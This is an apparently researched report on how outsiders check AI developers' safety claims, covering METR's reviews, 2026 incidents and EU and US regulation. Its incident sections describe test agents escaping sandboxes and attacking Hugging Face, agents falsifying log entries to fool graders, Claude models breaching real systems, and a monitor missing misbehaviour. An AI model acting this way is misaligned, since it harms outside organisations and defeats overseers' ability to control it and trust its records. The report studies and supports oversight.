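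The public cannot see most of that evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR said this left the public relying on its judgement more than it considered ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

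The second reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research would help others do the same. But outsiders can't judge how much of the removed text that reason covers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. In October 2025 the redactions had been small, and METR could explain in a few sentences why they did little harm. Although METR saw far more a year later, the public could check much less of the evidence it relied on. A second reviewer with the same access could test METR's estimate without publishing the sensitive details, but none had done so.

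METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. This lets readers who cannot see the evidence judge how much they are taking on trust. METR also gave reasons for caution about its own estimate. The acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, and METR might have missed some bottlenecks, because its view of them had changed during the assessment.

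According to thezvi, METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that it did not simply find what it expected. A reviewer whose findings differ from its expectations is harder to accuse of confirmation bias, though it can also overcorrect for having been wrong.

Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold is a further difficulty because, unlike Gujarat's limit of 150 milligrams of dust, it leaves room for informed people to disagree about the same data. A developer can then deny having crossed it without misreporting any number. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, judged from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold, while METR said only that this was "plausible". Anthropic also writes the threshold itself and had revised it since the previous risk report.

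The review appeared almost four months after the report's coverage ended. The delay matters little for understanding how well Anthropic assesses itself, but a verdict on its July models was already out of date for decisions about the models it was using in November.

### When the outsider writes the assessment

In all five reviews, Anthropic chose the claims and METR responded to them. METR made its own assessment instead in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses the danger from AI agents that the four companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March.

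The companies gave METR access to their most capable models and to internal information. According to PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary, METR found that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's permission. METR also found that such deployments would not have withstood serious security measures.

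Anthropic's March report on Opus 4.6 covered one of the same dangers, a lasting rogue deployment inside the company, and argued that it contributed little to the risk of catastrophe. The two findings are compatible, because a small rogue deployment that security staff can shut down is not a catastrophe, but they leave readers with different impressions. An outsider who chooses the question can put in the headline that a lesser failure was already plausible, which a developer whose main claim is about catastrophe has no need to do.

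This makes the outsider more independent of the developer's assumptions, which a reviewer who starts from the developer's text can easily absorb. It also means that one author applies the same approach to four companies, whereas a reader of four separate self-assessments would have to work out whether "very low" meant the same thing in each.

Having METR write the assessment also has drawbacks. Outside authors are prone to confirmation bias too, so METR's assessment also needs a reviewer. Developers, meanwhile, no longer have to work out why their own systems are safe. If METR had assessed Opus 4 without a report from Anthropic, it might never have learned which arguments the company was relying on.

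METR still depended on the companies for information, and they could redact its text. It stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Participation was voluntary, so readers learn nothing about developers that did not take part. METR plans to repeat the review, and a developer that later withdrew would at least attract questions.

### One reviewer and a willing developer

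Confidential access did not allow METR to verify everything it was told. In October 2025 it asked how Anthropic had calculated the growth between models in "effective compute", an estimate of how much computation a model would have taken to train with a fixed set of methods. The figure mattered because a large jump would make surprising new abilities more likely. Anthropic explained part of its method and compared a later test score with earlier trends, but METR could not directly verify the estimate. A financial auditor would trace such a number back to the original records. METR reports that its staff have also spent weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that they found new vulnerabilities in both.

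METR wrote all five reviews, so any blind spot in its thinking may affect each of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants.

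The objection about authority is correct and applies to any external review. METR's record on independence is better than Gyges's conclusion suggests, since it published two findings in 2026 that Anthropic had reason to dislike. Social ties might still influence which questions METR thinks of asking. That influence would not show in its published disagreements, and only a reviewer from a different social circle could reveal it.

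Each additional reviewer is another place from which secrets can leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. A developer can fairly consider such incidents when deciding whom to admit, but it can also use them as an excuse to turn reviewers away.

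The reviews also covered only part of what Anthropic assessed. The August risk report disclosed that a classifier, a filter meant to block dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, which neither of METR's autumn reviews covered. METR's agreement about misalignment and automated research therefore does not support the section on those weapons.

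Anthropic invited METR in, answered most of its questions and reported mistakes it could have kept quiet. Companies that volunteer for scrutiny are probably easier to review than others, just as the US facilities with clean records were more likely to keep their promises. When METR asked about training pressure, Anthropic searched its own records and withdrew its earlier, favorable answer that the pressure was negligible. A less willing developer could have repeated that answer, and METR would have had only one employee interview to check it against.

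## The incidents of 2026 as a check on developers' self-reports

A reader can also compare what a developer reported with what happened afterwards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not covered its contractors' traffic. None of these events was a catastrophe, so they do not disprove a claim that catastrophic risk is low. But readers can use them to check the smaller claims it depends on, for example that tests would reveal bad behaviour before release and that staff would notice a model breaking out.

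| Event | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (who was responsible) |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | After 23 July, when it began to search | 30 July |
| An earlier Anthropic model breaches outside systems | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
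| Anthropic's filters do not run on contractors' traffic | May 2025 to April 2026 | After its February risk report | 14 August |

### The victim disclosed first

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet. They escaped, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A model that OpenAI used only for internal research drove most of the attack.

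According to the dates in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), reconstructs how OpenAI learned of its role. According to Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials after an internal investigation, and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

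OpenAI went public the next day, but it had been slow to notice the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and by 26 June some had gained administrator access to an internal system. The evidence had been in OpenAI's own records for about two months before the attack.

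The full account came out in stages. OpenAI first described the message board in a conference talk on 5 August and published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. Someone who relied on the company's first statement would have had to revise their view twice within five weeks.

OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails it uses for released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, a safety case for the released product could have been sound while the same company's research tests were out of control. A reader who wants to know whether the developer is safe, and not just its product, needs a safety case that covers both released products and research tests.

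### What METR and Redwood Research could check

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the software that would score them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that software worked.

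The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models to analyse the data. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's infrastructure themselves or run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that model was unavailable to its own researchers too.

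The original plan was for two days on site. During the first two visits the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. From these, the investigators might have seen the worst behaviour without learning how common it was. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and on the third visit supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The team substantially expanded and revised its findings each time. A report written after two days would have been less reliable, and its readers could not easily have known that.

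The investigators then tested whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of this size is likely to reveal a large omission. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts behind 10% of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no matching transcript. If it had held back 1%, there was a 37% chance that the sample would have missed the omission. The copy of the board also came from OpenAI, so the check could not detect conversations that took place elsewhere. The team found some of those, but judged them a small minority.

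At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that the agents had falsified, a problem that would not arise in an ordinary audit. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials, meant to deceive the scoring software rather than people. But a developer's logs are usually the best evidence of what a model did, and here the models had learned to alter some of them. OpenAI's September proposal to store transcripts where nobody can edit them afterwards would not solve this problem if a model can falsify an entry before it is stored.

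The other weakness is that the team used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, because people could not read so much material in six days. Instances of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. It made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

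OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, all about what the agents did and why. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the outsiders to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from that week in July.

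OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it, and they marked one cut, about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. They did not see the company's technical report before publication and were not asked to check it. Their work is therefore strong evidence about the attack, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe that OpenAI has found the cause or fixed it. METR had earlier set out what a full inquiry would cover, including which training runs had encouraged the behaviour. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

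### The breach that Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A week later, Anthropic reported that it had examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. In each, Claude was supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated target, but a testing partner had accidentally left the environment connected to the internet, and Claude broke into a real organisation's systems.

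Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts that the company came across in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, the January breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its cybersecurity tests. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

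The fourth incident, in January, also raised the longest known delay in noticing a breach from about three months to about seven. The earlier figure came from a letter to Anthropic by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, which relied on the company's own account and dated the earliest incident to April. The office also objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

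Anthropic corrected its explanation as well as the number. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. After a closer study, the company concluded that Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish its task. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A reader of the July report would have blamed a badly configured test, although part of the problem was the model's own behavior.

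The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so three runs would miss the behaviour less than 1% of the time. Anthropic designed the simulation after it knew what to look for, so this result somewhat overstates how well a test designed before release would have worked.

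During training, Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that taught it to respect limits and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests. This was a faint warning, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now regards leaving out the exercises as a mistake. An outside reviewer could have questioned a decision like this beforehand, if the reviewer had known that there were two versions.

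The incidents also let Anthropic test a safeguard from its August risk report, a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Claude's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. It was designed mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, and this failure doesn't prove that it would miss such sabotage. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which stop a run as it happens, reliably catch these incidents. But the company built them after the incidents, and misbehaviour that nobody anticipated will be a harder test.

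The UK's AI Security Institute separately found similar behaviour. On 4 August, it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the behaviour did not depend on the faulty set-up at Anthropic's partner.

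In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The initial period of the investigation was eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI. METR could ask for transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it.

### Eleven months without filters

The filter failure lasted longest, and it directly concerned a self-report. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as very low. It had used filters to block dangerous requests since May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the scale at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting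 that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught, so nobody could find the problem by checking the logs.

Anthropic later had the model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed on these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. Its evidence is fairly good, though a harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag would not have reached the staff.

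Anthropic has since corrected its February rating to "low", because the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Even with that omission, every statement in the report about the filters could have been accurate for the traffic they covered. METR's review of the report covered only automated research, so it did not check this section.

### From "very low" to "low"

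The other rating to change was for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic raised from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. But it added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it chose the higher rating because it was less certain. According to the review Claude wrote for the same report, senior people at the company argued on both sides.

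The incidents were new evidence about how well Anthropic notices misbehaviour, so The Next Web draws too sharp a distinction when it concludes that the rating rose because of uncertainty and not because of new evidence. This evidence affects every argument that begins with "we would have seen it". thezvi makes the same point when he asks whether the company can be sure it would notice misbehaviour, since it overlooked the breaches until it searched because of OpenAI. He agrees with the rating of "low" and says he would have chosen it even if he had accepted nearly all of Anthropic's claims.

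The new rating is more cautious but harder for an outsider to check. A reader can look for faults in an argument that leads to "very low", but has to trust the company's judgement about how large a margin for doubt to add. Anthropic also issued the August rating before it had published the fourth incident or its harsher account of the first three. Because it defines neither rating by a number, outsiders cannot tell whether those discoveries should have raised the rating again.

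### Two readings of the same events

People who distrust self-reports can point to February, when Anthropic rated two risks as very low while the filters were off and a model had already broken into an outside system without anyone noticing. METR's reviews in March and May did not discover the breach either. Claude's review in August described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and reported that Anthropic had redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment.

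The breaches also weaken an argument that both developers and reviewers use, that nothing bad has happened so far. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's models broke into an outside system in the past six months. The company's silence lowers that estimate to about 4% if it would notice such a breach 90% of the time, but only to about 26% if it would notice 20% of the time. Before July, outsiders had little basis for choosing between these detection rates. The delays at both companies are evidence for the lower rate.

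On the more favourable reading, outside scrutiny worked. Hugging Face's response helped OpenAI identify its own agents, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and the preparations for METR uncovered the fourth incident. Both companies then published a good deal that embarrassed them. Anthropic included Claude's criticisms in its risk report, released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and corrected an old rating that few outsiders could have challenged. thezvi became moderately more positive about Anthropic after reading the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected it to disclose them all.

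The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. But the outsiders whose involvement was decisive were a victim, a competitor and a reviewer who needed raw transcripts. None of the breaches came to light because someone found a fault in a published safety argument. The developers had to search their own records, as with METR's earlier question about training pressure.

This kind of scrutiny also depends on luck. Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an intrusion and disclose it within days. A smaller victim might not have noticed, and OpenAI might then have taken longer to discover what its agents had done.

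### Why there is no error rate

Neither reading shows how often a developer's statements about safety turn out to be wrong. The first three Anthropic incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, which means Claude broke into a real system in roughly one in 23,500 runs where it might have reached the internet. To measure the reliability of self-reports instead, someone would have to list the claims in many reports and check each one against the facts, including claims that nobody has had reason to doubt.

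Even the number of breaches is uncertain. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and the wider second search found those three and the fourth. This overlap is weak evidence that few others remain, because the searches were not independent. Both relied on AI models to read the transcripts, and the people who designed the second already knew what the four incidents looked like. Both searches could have missed a kind of breach that Claude does not recognise as one.

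The cases are also a poor sample of the industry, because both companies investigated and published their findings, while a developer that has reported nothing may not have looked. Nor are the two companies' reports independent, since OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search.

The favourable reading has no comparison group either. Nobody can observe whether Anthropic would have found the breaches later, or at all, without OpenAI's disclosure. A better estimate would require several developers to search comparable records by the same method. An outsider would plant a few known incidents in those records to measure how many each search finds.

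## AI laws that require outside review or allow inspection

METR could question Anthropic's staff and read its internal reports only because Anthropic agreed to it. Some public authorities no longer need a developer's agreement, but their powers vary widely. The main regimes for frontier AI compared as follows in December 2026:

| | What the developer must write | Outside check the law requires | What an authority can demand or test | Maximum penalty for a false or missing statement |
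|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A report on each of its most capable models, for the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Documents, and access to the model up to the level of the developer's own staff | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California (SB 53) | A public safety framework, and a public report with each new model | None | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but no tests of the model | $1 million per violation |
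| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Public safety protocols | None | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | None | Whatever the developer agrees to | None |

### The EU's model report and its outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who must address risks of large-scale harm. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety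 and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

Under the safety chapter, a developer must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, before putthe model on the market. In the report, the developer has to justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report is effectively a safety case, although it isn't called one. However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) specifies that the chapter covers models, not the systems that companies build with them. The AI Office would therefore learn a good deal about the model underlying chatbot M but little about the hospital that installs the chatbot.

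A signatory must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says the developer must give them adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The team that reviewed DeepMind's scheming safety case did not have access to any of these.

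Two exceptions weaken the duty to use outside evaluators. One lets a developer go without them if it cannot secure any after reasonable efforts. Since few organisations can do this work, this exception may apply often, especially when several developers release models at once.

A developer may also skip the evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, comparable performance on benchmarks counts towards this similarity. But models with similar scores can still differ in important ways, as Anthropic's two versions of Mythos 5 did.

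The developer chooses the evaluator, as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old rules. The Commission can test the same model itself, which could keep a European evaluator honest.

### What the Commission may demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can escalate in steps:

1. It requests documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
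2. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer, after hearing its side. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A simple majority of a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also issue an alert that allows the Commission to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

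*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the European Commission's rules for evaluations. The Commission may ask for access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers set in training) and the computers that run it. It may inspect and change the state of the system while using it, and its access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees". A developer that refuses this white-box access risks a fine.

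The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could learn from the logs which tasks the inspectors use and prepare its next model for them. Even with logging off, a model could still recognise a test by itself.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the AI provider under review or another provider. These ties count against an expert but do not automatically rule one out. METR and Apollo Research have both worked with several large developers, so some of the most experienced reviewers would have the most ties to declare. The rules cover independence from the developer's money and control, but not whether the expert shares the developer's assumptions.

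In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law. It can impose fines for up to five years after the conduct. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a normal limit of ten years in total. The developer of M could therefore still be fined for a false statement about it long after M has gone out of use, which is important when a breach can go unnoticed for seven months.

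Staff and equipment limit these powers in practice. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough. If a thorough evaluation took four people 11 weeks, about as long as METR studied Anthropic's research data, the unit could complete roughly 40 a year, working on nothing else. Facilities may be a tighter limit. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

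### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

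OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before announcing them publicly, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies then supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

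Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said that by December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, although these might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore publicly taken only the first of its four steps in these two cases, and had not yet shown that it would test a model against a developer's wishes.

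The Act also might not cover the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before the model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption covers the companies' tests. But Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption looks strongest for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI used it only for internal research. It is weaker when a model used for research is also sold, because the developer must assess that model's risks however it is using the model. If the lawyers are right, European inspectors could examine the safety case for a product but not the research in which the worst incidents of 2026 took place.

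### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. It applies mainly to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any.

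SB 53 also requires these companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This requirement covers the research phase more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. The companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but must keep the full text for five years so that an investigator can later compare the two.

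SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. It gives no official the power to test a model, so the state depends on people inside the company to reveal that a statement is false. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. In the survey of Boeing's representatives, many feared the consequences of speaking up, which suggests that such protection is needed.

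In September 2026 California's governor signed two further bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, which would give those developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 originally proposed a public register of AI auditors, through which people could report an auditor's misconduct. Neither bill, in its original form, required developers to submit a safety case to anyone. A register would help readers find out whether others had complained about an auditor. Unlike the inspections that financial auditors undergo, it would not reveal poor work that nobody had noticed.

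Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, developers earn back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release. By the time an auditor reports, a newer model may have replaced it. The auditor could still determine whether the developer had run the tests it had promised in its framework.

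New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. It also creates an office for AI within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

These laws differ greatly in how strongly they deter lying. Suppose a developer with yearly sales of $10 billion would lose $50 million by admitting a flaw and postponing a release. The EU could fine it up to $300 million, so concealment would not pay if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum were at least one in six. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million for one false statement. That fine alone would not make concealment unprofitable, even if discovery were certain, unless the state could prove at least 50 violations. Bad publicity, private lawsuits and court orders probably deter a large developer more than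 SB 53's penalty does.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He makes two claims, both under general state law. He alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety.

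IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents that Bonta mentions as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for OpenAI, though a court could count differently. The more serious threats are court orders to change how the company tests its models and to give up profits.

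OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta had served an investigative subpoena in October. OpenAI was already bound by an agreement, signed when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, that included an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

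OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The objection raises a valid point, whatever the merits of the case. If states first sue the companies that report the most incidents, other companies have less reason to report their own, by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, and may look less hard for them.

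A ruling that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive would make false statements riskier for any developer to publish. Developers could respond by checking their statements more carefully or by making them vaguer. A company that writes only that it "takes safety seriously" is hard to sue, but readers learn nothing from the statement. No court had ruled on either claim when the press reported the suit.

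### Federal bills and federal testing

No federal law requires outside review of frontier models. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke their licences if their work proved inadequate.

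Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This reservation is serious because a verifier's warning has little value if the government has to wait for an emergency before acting on it.

The bill would also set national standards so that rules don't differ from state to state. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. A federal law of this kind could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

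Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Democrats then won both chambers. Maria Cantwell, who may now return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed continuous testing by the government and independent experts, and independent audits before release. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

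The federal government tests models, mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In mid-2026 an executive order set up a nominally voluntary classified testing programme, but Hyperdimensional, a newsletter by a former White House staff member, argues that it became a licensing system in practice. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies, but nobody could say what a developer had to do to get approval. Officials had fired the centre's new head within days of hiring him.

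This is one critic's account, and the critic accepts that the government's security concerns were legitimate. But if the criteria for such a test are secret or do not exist, outsiders who want to rely on it can learn from an approval only that officials no longer object, not which claim they checked.

### The United Kingdom's testers

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It has no statutory power to obtain a model, demand records or delay a release. For someone deciding whether to rely on a safety case, its work is therefore external review rather than regulatory inspection.

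The developer does not fund the institute, and the institute's test of Mythos 5 helped to show that a faulty set-up did not fully explain the model's behaviour. But the institute depends on the developer for time and access, and the developer could offer less of both for the next model if it disliked the findings.

### One false statement in Brussels, Sacramento and London

Suppose M's developer states that M cannot give an amateur serious help in breaking into a company's network, but M failed test B only because the testers stopped each run after an hour. M succeeds when given a day. One engineer noticed this and told her manager, who left it out of the safety case.

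Under EU law, several people could discover the error. The outside evaluators could let M run for a day, unless the developer had avoided evaluation by claiming that M was similarly safe to an earlier model. Officials at the AI Office could ask how long each run lasted, and the developer would risk a fine if its answer was misleading. They could also demand the test records or repeat the test. The engineer could use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which Mätzler mentions along with a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. If the Commission established that the statement was wrong, it could order better safeguards or take M off the market. But the error could still go unnoticed unless somebody thought of the time limit or the engineer spoke up.

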